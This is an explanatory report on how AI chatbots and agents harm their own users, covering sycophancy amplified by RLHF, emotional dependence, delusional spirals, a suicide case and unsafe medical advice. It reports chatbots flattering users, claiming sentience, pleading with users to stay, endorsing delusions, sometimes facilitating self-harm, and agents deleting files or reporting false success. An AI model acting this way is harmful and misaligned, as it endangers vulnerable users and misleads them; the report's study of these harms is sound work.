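# Measuring and mitigating user harms caused by AI systems

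## What counts as harm to a user

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm the people who use them. Most of the systems this report covers are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast quantities of existing text. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many kinds of task. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. AI agents do things for the user, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Researchers, journalists and bereaved families have linked these systems to delusions, emotional dependence, dangerous advice, lost skills, leaked secrets and deleted data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people used the leading systems each week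 by early 2026, so a harm that affects one user in ten thousand would affect at least 70,000 people.

It is often hard to tell from a conversation whether it harmed the user. A companion chatbot might greet a returning user with "I missed you." A man with plenty of friends would see this as a pleasantry and forget it. A widow who has stopped returning her sister's calls may take it as a reason to stay home again. Someone who already suspects that the chatbot is conscious and held captive would treat it as evidence. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same empathic sentence may console one user, entrap another and strengthen a third's delusion.

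Repetition also affects whether a chatbot's behaviour harms a user. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, class a chatbot's claim to have emotions as a risk factor, meaning an observable behaviour that makes harm more likely but is not itself harm. They separately list attachment reinforcement, in which the chatbot pleads with the user to stay or come back because it needs the company. One such line in an otherwise ordinary chat may do no harm, but the same line every night for three months is more likely to.

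### User harm, misuse and harm to others

User harm is a lasting or serious loss to a person that results from their own use of an AI system. The loss may affect the person's health, money, relationships, abilities, privacy or grasp of reality, and it must have already happened. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes risk, the probability of a hazard beforehand, from harm, a setback that has happened, but it counts fear and anxiety about AI as setbacks in themselves.

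The words "their own use" exclude misuse, where the user harms somebody else. The victim of a cloned-voice scam or a fake nude image may never have used the program that made it. The words also exclude harm to society at large, such as job losses or widespread propaganda, and harm to people on whom an organisation uses AI, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool. Some cases that look like misuse still count as harm to the user. A student who has a chatbot write their homework breaks the school's rules, but also misses out on the learning. If a hacker hides instructions in an email and the recipient's AI agent follows them, the hacker has misused the agent, but the recipient is harmed through their own use of it.

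Harm to a user's family is hard to classify. The lawyer Melodi Dinçer told Research Money, in *AI chatbots being used as friends, confidants and therapists are causing harm*, that her organisation hears from families about the damage chatbots do. The organisation is involved in Megan Garcia's suit against the maker of Character.AI. Garcia alleges that a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself. If the allegation is right, his death is user harm, and her bereavement is a consequence of that harm, since she was not the user. The distinction is harder to draw in a case from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), in which a chatbot undermined a user's trust in caregivers, and the user began self-harming and turned away from parental support. Both the user and the parents are harmed by the estrangement. A sensible rule is to use the family's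 evidence, since a dead or deluded user can give none, but to count the family's own losses separately.

### Behaviour, mechanism, outcome and circumstance

Much of the confusion about chatbot harm comes from using "harm" to mean several things. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's report *AI Safety* summarises a workshop on defining and measuring these harms, attended by researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts. Participants stressed the difference between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them, and the social and developmental contexts that shape a user's experience. The chatbot's behaviour should be treated as a separate category because, as Akpinar and colleagues argue, it is the part that developers can observe and change most directly.

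In the widow's case, the behaviour is the chatbot saying "I missed you." The mechanism is that this leads her to feel expected, spend her evenings with the chatbot and leave her sister's calls unanswered. The outcome, if there is one, is a lost relationship or a deeper depression months later. The circumstance is that her husband has died and she lives alone.

The same chatbot behaviour can harm users through different mechanisms. The 2026 study *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* proposes that the danger varies with the user's profile. It predicts that a chatbot may reinforce unusual beliefs in someone vulnerable to psychosis and intensify dependence in someone with insecure attachment. The study tested chatbots on simulated users, which are language models playing a person, so its evidence covers how chatbots respond but not what happens to patients. Different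 behaviours can also lead to the same harm. Xu and colleagues argue that a chatbot that offers warm reassurance and one that coolly lists options can do the same damage if they are available without limit.

The personal circumstances that affect whether a user is harmed are harder to identify than they seem. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. From their answers, it identifies 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of personal context. One participant described a chatbot that gave potentially harmful diet plans to a person with an eating disorder, though the same plans might have little effect on someone else.

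Xu and colleagues prefer, with good reason, to describe such contexts as vulnerable situations, which begin and end, rather than list vulnerable groups. A person who is not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. A 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving fits several groups at once, and the rules for those groups may conflict. Xu and colleagues make an exception for children because a chatbot may shape what a child expects of relationships without any sign of it in the conversation, so age is the only warning available.

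People's circumstances also affect whether they use a chatbot. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* reports that people turn to general-purpose chatbots when they are alone, often when they are emotionally vulnerable. A finding that heavy users are lonelier therefore does not show whether the chatbot made them lonelier.

### Expert taxonomies and users' own complaints

The broadest expert classification is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by domain, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. User harm has no domain of its own. Leaked data falls under privacy, false answers under misinformation, and most of the rest under human-computer interaction, which has one subdomain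 for "overreliance and unsafe use" and another for loss of agency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the first subdomain to include trusting a chatbot, emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which combines mechanisms of harm with outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also spread user harm across their classes, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market.

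In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Mia Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that depends on journalism, to trace the "chain of harm" that links a system's behaviour to the damage. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms, three of them intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but does damage because of the setting in which it is used. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved AI failures.

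Integration harm is the useful addition here because it includes harm from systems that may be working as their designers intended, such as a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until two in the morning. But Hoffmann concedes that an incident database rarely captures such cases, because overreliance in education and the effects of companion chatbots on relationships seldom occur as single events.

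Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They then had it group those posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without reference to any existing taxonomy. These fully cover 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains and partly cover eight. They leave out concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare, which people do not often post about as things that happened to them.

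The posts add detail. Privacy complaints fall into four types, including leaked personal information and the use of private data for training without consent. One user came back to find that an AI agent had deleted an entire home directory. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, concern grief over an AI companion that a company had altered or withdrawn, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy the researchers reviewed. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o.

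User frustration is the largest category, at 45% of posts, but much of it is routine complaints about the product. The category for psychological distress holds about 82,000 posts, but about 41,000 of them fall under anxiety and existential distress, which covers dread about careers and the future that people can feel without ever using a chatbot. Addiction and dependency account for about 19,000 posts and severe mental health crises for about 5,400. The people worst affected are the least likely to post, since someone who believes a delusion has no reason to complain about it.

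### Where to draw the line

*Severity and duration.* Any definition of harm needs a threshold, and the count depends heavily on where it is set. Chandra and colleagues analysed 290 bad experiences, about half of which had interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. Counting only effects that lasted longer than a few weeks would therefore exclude at least 62% of the cases. Everyone in the survey had joined it because of a bad experience, so these figures are not rates among users in general. Under the definition above, a harm counts if it is either "lasting or serious". A skill that fades over two years counts because the harm is lasting, and a single answer that leads to an overdose counts because the harm is serious, but an afternoon's irritation does not count.

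A user can be harmed without objecting. In a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together, the user is often delighted with the chatbot. Requiring a complaint would, however, respect people's own judgement of their lives. Xu and colleagues warn that once a system labels users as fragile, others can use the label to justify overruling what those users say they need, and some of the Redditors who mourned GPT-4o resented being called delusional. A better test than requiring a complaint is whether the user would object afterwards, knowing how the use had affected them. Somebody else has to judge for users who never recover, because the test can't be applied to them.

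*What to compare the AI with.* The harm attributed to a chatbot depends on the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot leads 3% of people who ask about drug doses to a dangerous conclusion, while a search engine leads 6% there and a pharmacist 1%. The chatbot then halves the danger compared with the search engine but triples it compared with the pharmacist. None of the usual baselines is free of harm. Hoffmann notes that search engines boosted anti-vaccine misinformation during the coronavirus pandemic. Without AI, a user may call a friend or may have nobody to talk to, since many people open a chatbot because they are alone. Xu and colleagues point out that a user whom one company turns away may go to a less guarded chatbot.

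*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) includes a table of harm types that compares general-purpose chatbots built on language models with other kinds of AI, including narrower, task-specific tools. The table classifies only the chatbots as strongly linked to every type of harm, and it gives no measured rates.

The right baseline for judging whether using an AI system caused someone a loss is what they would have done without it. A human adviser's performance can instead serve as a standard for the system. For example, society might hold a chatbot to a pharmacist's error rate even when every pharmacy is closed and the user could not have consulted a pharmacist.

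*Whether benefits offset harm.* Xu and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots supported isolated users and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. Weighing some benefits against harms is reasonable for a single user, because a person who is much less lonely and slightly too attached may be better off. But the result depends on when the effects are measured, since a chatbot can relieve loneliness tonight while displacing the friendships that would have relieved it next year. Offsetting one person's harm with other people's benefits is harder to justify. Comfort to a thousand users does not undo one death, and a study that reports only the average effect can miss the death. Recording benefits and harms separately, as drug trials do with adverse events, is safer.

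### The case for a narrow definition and for a broad one

A narrow definition would count deaths, injuries, psychiatric emergencies and large financial losses. Almost everyone agrees that these are harms, and hospital, court or bank records can confirm them. Such records are useful because researchers have neither a list of AI-inflicted harms nor methods to measure them, as the psychiatrist John Torous says in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, there is still little evidence that a chatbot's design features generally cause emotional or relational harm across a population, although evidence of correlation is growing. A legislature that adopts a broad definition may therefore regulate on the basis of causal links that nobody has shown. A broad definition can also obscure the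 most serious harms. In the Reddit figures, 5,400 posts about severe crises can be overlooked among 260,000 about frustration.

The argument for counting harms broadly is that a narrow count misses those that leave no record, such as a lapsed friendship or a forgotten skill. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* argues that many hazards to individuals are underreported, and that measures against one harm at a time don't address the full range. Small losses may also add up to more than rare catastrophes when hundreds of millions of people bear them. They may also come first. Emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that harms the user's relationships, obligations or well-being, can build for months before there is an emergency.

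The broad definition is better for research because it captures losses that could not be recovered from a narrower record, and analysts can still pick out the severe cases. This argument is weaker for law, where the definition determines who must pay.

The table below lists the main types of harm. The last column lists what a study would have to record about the person. Many studies record only the information in the middle column, because that is what a transcript shows.

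| Type of harm | Typical behaviour or trigger | Outcome usually measured |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion | Affirming a false belief; claiming to be conscious | Strength of the belief; diagnosis; hospital admission |
| Emotional reliance | Claiming emotions; pleading with the user to stay | Scores for loneliness and dependence; time with other people |
| Self-harm and disordered eating | Supplying methods or extreme diets; encouraging despair | Self-injury, suicide attempts and deaths; eating-disorder symptoms |
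| Grief over a lost companion | The provider changes or withdraws the model | Level of distress and how long it lasts |
| Loss from bad advice | Confident false answers; flattery in place of candour | Quality of the user's decision; injury; money lost |
| Lost skills | Doing the work for the user | Performance on a task without AI |
| Exposed private data | Leaking or inferring personal details | Records exposed; fraud that follows |
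| Damage by an AI agent | Acting without confirmation; reporting false success | Files, money or account access lost |

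## Emotional dependence, delusion and self-harm

Emotional reliance, delusional spirals and suicidal crises often involve the same chatbot behaviours. One of the best studied is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Much of it comes from how developers train chatbots.

### How training on human approval rewards agreement

A chatbot starts as a model trained to continue text. Developers often then train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers by how much raters would like them. Developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from the original model.

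*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A rater may not know that a belief is false, or may find a correction less pleasant to read. In either case, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

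Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training then does with that bias. For a prompt x and an answer y, ideal training turns the original model π_base into a new model π:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward, and β is how strongly the developer optimizes for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and that the raters' bias gives every endorsing answer half a point more reward than every correcting one. With β = 1, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, and the rate goes from 30% to 41%. With β = 4, the same bias raises the rate to 76%.

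The effect also depends on how often the model endorses the belief to begin with. With β = 1, a model that endorses it 1% of the time rises to only 1.6%. Amplification can therefore raise endorsement most where the model has no firm answer of its own, which probably includes many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether a theory is promising or a sister is being unfair.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, and that this bias predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed. The problem has also occurred in public use, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

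Some critics blame commercial motives instead. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, argues in the NPR story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026) that the business model is to keep users engaged for as long as possible. She may be right, but the mathematics shows that a company could produce a model that flatters users without intending to.

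### How the effects build over weeks

Sycophancy matters more when combined with other chatbot features. If a chatbot talks as if it had feelings, its praise seems to come from someone. If it also remembers past conversations, the praise seems to come from someone who knows the user. And because it is always available, it can answer while the user's friends are asleep.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. Drawing on earlier research, they explain that these relationships appeal to users because a chatbot needs no care in return, so users need not fear rejection, and because its simulated memory lets them believe in a continuing commitment. They mainly propose that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user already has, which would explain why some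 people find relief and others get worse. But all 30 relationships were ongoing, so the interviews did not include people who had left in distress or out of boredom.

People often come to rely on chatbots emotionally after first using them for practical tasks. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose assistants start using them for social and emotional support within a few days, often without intending to. Harmful attachment grows more slowly, so its early signs are hard to spot. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes similar histories from nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. They had often begun with productivity or creative work, then moved to venting or role-play, and several came to see the chatbot as alive.

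### Attachment and the displacement of other people

People who come to depend on a chatbot usually first turn to it because of loneliness, a failing relationship or a worry they would be embarrassed to tell a friend. The chatbot responds warmly and immediately. The user feels better and turns to it sooner the next time, so their friends hear about problems later or not at all. These friendships weaken even though each exchange with the chatbot may be harmless or even kind.

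One woman in a study of companion chatbots credited her chatbot, Alaric, which played a romantic partner, with helping to keep her alive. When Alaric expressed support and admiration, she replied that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Another time, she complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers, and wondered whether it cared if she came back. She had begun to feel obligations to the chatbot, and changes in its behaviour could hurt her.

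*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a taxonomy of relational risks and separates ordinary reliance, meaning turning to an AI for comfort, from overreliance. The line is fairly clear when people use AI to make decisions, because they rely on it too much when they accept a wrong answer. Comfort has no wrong answer in that sense, so Nguyen and colleagues look for a change in the kind of reliance. It becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening is not overreliant for that reason alone, but he may be if he can't stop, or if he no longer trusts his own judgement of a quarrel until he has checked it with the chatbot. This overreliance is close to emotional reliance as defined earlier, except that it does not have to harm the user.

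The taxonomy lists 14 user behaviours relevant to overreliance and, separately, 35 relational harms. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and at least one of the harms in 10.5%.

The two most common behaviours behind the first figure were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is inherently harmful. The more worrying signs were rare. Users made claims of exclusivity in five transcripts and said they had no need to talk to others in five, and the coders found compulsive return once. Just five transcripts supplied 61% of the user messages that contained any of the coded behaviours.

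The harm figure should also be interpreted with care. Most of the coded harms were negative emotions, anger, distress or dependency, which need not be lasting or serious. One woman felt bad after a chat made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, which is arguably a benefit. The coders also counted dependency as a harm, so it is unsurprising that they found harm alongside emotional dependence. However, a transcript won't show that a friendship has lapsed if the user never mentions it. The coders recorded displacement of a human relationship only once, but half of the chat histories with usable dates spanned no more than a few hours. Randomised trials on loneliness are a better test of whether chatbots displace people.

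The process could stop at the point where the user starts to rely on the chatbot's judgement instead of their own, or to shut other people out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot might then ask for the user's own view before giving advice, or encourage other sources of support. Encouraging other support works only if the user has access to it. One user's chatbot urged her to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

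### The delusional spiral

People who enter a delusional spiral may already hold a false belief, but many start with only a hobby or a half-formed idea. One user in a Stanford-led study began by discussing physics with a chatbot. The chatbot gave an erroneous explanation, and the user concluded from it that they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot then flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies.

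Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected 19 such histories for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their logs, advertising through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, which supports people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The remaining 19 contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

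The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, covering sycophancy, delusional content, declarations of love or friendship, mental health, and talk of self-harm or violence. A language model (an "LLM judge") then applied the codes to every message.

The paper coded more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, a broad category that includes simply summarising what the user has said. It is more telling that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because when people checked a sample of 560 messages, they found 116 false alarms and only eight misses.

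Most spirals centred on beliefs about the chatbot itself. Stanford's *Canada Policy Testimony* (2026), given to a Canadian Senate committee, reports that almost all participants believed their chatbot was conscious, had a personality or had extraordinary capabilities. In the logs, all 19 participants at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in all but one participant's logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in a long one may be more likely to turn romantic.

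*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbot pushes the user further into delusion or only echoes someone who would have become deluded anyway, using logs from 19 users in the same project. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages, and this effect fades over the following turns. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either one to its own later messages.

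A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. So the user tends to set off a sharp rise in delusional content and the chatbot keeps it going, partly by staying consistent with what it has already written.

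This two-way model fitted the logs much better than a model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. That is evidence against the theory that the chatbot only echoes the user, but it does not prove causation, because a sleepless week or a developing illness could make a person's messages more delusional whatever the chatbot replied.

If the finding holds, what a chatbot does after its first bad reply matters a great deal. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether it can recover, and *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests for delusion-linked behaviour. Simply telling the user they are wrong is not enough, since flat contradiction often fails with delusions, but the chatbot can at least stop adding to the theory and defending it. One user brought articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against their own belief, which could have helped them abandon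 it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

Starting a new conversation may also help a user leave a harmful exchange, because the model no longer sees the earlier messages. Memory features make this less effective, and users can bring the old context back themselves. One participant had the chatbot write a ritual message describing its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation to restore the same character.

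Because the sample was self-selected, it can't show how common spirals are. The Human Line Project's founder told Futurism that the group had received 350 cases, but nobody knows what share of all cases that is. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that chatbots flatter deluded users more than other people, such as users with sound business plans. Moore and colleagues had no clinical diagnoses, and one participant supplied 31% of the messages. Of the messages whose model could be identified from the logs, 81% involved GPT-4o, so the study's percentages may not hold for newer chatbots. The study does establish that these exchanges happen, at great length, and that the chatbot often adds new material to the delusion.

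### A crisis that the chatbot does not interrupt

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. She had left her job the year before and spent the summer travelling, then moved in with her parents that autumn as her mental health worsened. According to MPR News, her parents found her doctors and a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. None of them knew she was suicidal.

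Months later, Rottenberg's best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had mostly used it for ordinary things such as recipes, cover letters and puppy names. But she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. The prompt told it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*.

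ChatGPT did refer Rottenberg to outside help, despite the prompt. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, naming emergency contacts and calling 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever called. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the long bulleted answers were easy to ignore. Rottenberg later asked ChatGPT to write a note to her parents. It refused twice and wrote the note the third time she asked.

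Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and read the log for NPR, says that ChatGPT responded to what Rottenberg asked for but not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have first asked when the suicidal thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT could have helped Rottenberg work out how to tell her therapist, and it should also have changed course when she first asked for a note. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, goes further, arguing that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human and that suggesting they call one may not be enough.

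Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships, and her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can test this for one person. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her condition and might have hidden it just as well without ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that it has since strengthened how ChatGPT responds in such moments, with advice from mental health experts.

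Her case shows how a chatbot can fail someone without encouraging suicide outright. The user tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and a reason to keep them secret. The chatbot expresses sympathy and gives a helpline number, then goes back to helping with whatever the user asks next. Confiding in the chatbot may bring just enough relief that the user puts off telling a person.

Some chatbots do worse. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which their participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings after 66.2% of them, which can help, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven messages. This is weak evidence about chatbots in general, because the number is small and the participants were selected for bad experiences. One of the 19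 participants died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Families allege similar encouragement in the lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and of Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call delusional spirals "AI psychosis". The term is not a formal diagnosis, as the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon points out in *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging* (2026). Psychosis usually involves other symptoms besides delusions, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions".

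The dispute is about what the chatbot contributes. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes four roles. As a catalyst, the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. As a co-author, it develops a story with the user that encourages risky actions. It may also be merely the object of the delusion.

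Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, is the best-known advocate of a causal link between chatbots and psychosis. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts his 2023 argument that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and that this dissonance could trigger psychosis in predisposed people. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he is now personally "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but is calling for the systematic research that is still missing. Some clinical evidence has appeared since 2023. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes, co-written by Østergaard, that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and a published case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. Neither the review nor the case report can show what would have happened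 without the chatbot.

Sceptics point out that delusions have long involved the technology of their time. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Few people conclude from this that radio caused schizophrenia. On this view, a patient who would once have had delusions about television now has them about ChatGPT, and the illness is the same. It is also very hard to prove that a chatbot played the typology's catalyst role, particularly from media reports, which seldom include a full psychiatric history.

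The comparison with radio is limited because a chatbot, unlike a broadcast, can respond to a user's theory by agreeing with it, naming it and developing it further. Many researchers therefore take a middle position, that chatbots worsen or trigger illness in people already at risk. *Delusions by design?* argues that AI may validate or amplify delusional content, particularly in users vulnerable to psychosis. Hudon and a colleague have proposed a stress-vulnerability model, in which the chatbot would act as a stress on an existing vulnerability. Mehta and colleagues add that unusual beliefs are fairly common in healthy people and become an illness largely when conviction, preoccupation and distress grow. Spending hours a day elaborating a belief with a chatbot could plausibly increase all three.

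If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, psychosis should become no more common, and only its themes should change. If they trigger psychosis, some predisposed people should fall ill or relapse sooner, and heavy use should come before the symptoms. It is hard to tell which came first, because a person in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot. Showing that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no predisposition is even harder, because a predisposition often goes unnoticed until the first episode. For now, the evidence best supports the view that chatbots amplify delusions that have already begun to form. It is plausible that they also trigger psychosis in vulnerable people, but nobody has shown that they make otherwise healthy people psychotic.

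## Bad advice, lost skills, exposed data and mistakes by AI agents

AI systems can also harm people who feel no attachment to them. These users may act on a chatbot's wrong answer about a headache, never learn to do the work a chatbot does for them, or lose years of email because an agent had too much access.

### Why a knowledgeable chatbot may not help its user

In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. One scenario described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as treating themselves at home or calling an ambulance. Some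 used one of three AI chatbots, while a control group could use any other resource, such as an internet search.

When given medical scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time and did no better than the control group on either measure, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

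The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. A man with a headache might not think to mention that it came on within seconds. Slight changes in a question's wording also led to very different answers. The chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

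These problems compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users supply the essential details 60% of the time, that the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and that users pick it out from the other suggestions 60% of the time. Users would then identify the right condition in only 34% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). A model that always named the right condition when given the essential details would raise that to 36%.

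The control group in the trial did about as badly as the people who used chatbots, so on average the chatbots left people no better off than a search engine would have, but not clearly worse off. This supports a weaker claim than the warning from Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The average could still hide cases in which a chatbot steered someone away from a hospital. The participants were also imagining symptoms from a written description, and a person who is actually ill knows more about how they feel but may be too frightened to describe it well.

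### Medical advice from newer models

Developers have released much stronger models since the trial, but the evidence on their medical advice is mixed. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances of each to get 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In some of these cases, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

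OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partly support this objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The original test had made the chatbot pick one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. The three researchers tested five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without such rules. In an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 picked the right letter in four of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from no correct answers to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

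But the exam format explains only some of the errors. Across all 17 scenarios, the models recommended the right level of care 70.1% of the time when given messages written like a patient's and 63.6% of the time under exam rules. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the patient messages they used were artificial.

Other doctors have tried to measure how dangerous the mistakes are. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes the NOHARM study, which judged models' advice on 100 clinical cases against a benchmark developed by 29 physicians. In 8.9% of cases, the best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice that could cause severe harm. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 24.5%. These rates measure potential rather than actual harm, since a patient may ignore a bad answer or a pharmacist may catch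 the mistake.

A chatbot can make up for what users leave out by asking them questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study of 13,917 people who described their symptoms in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate. Their lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions.

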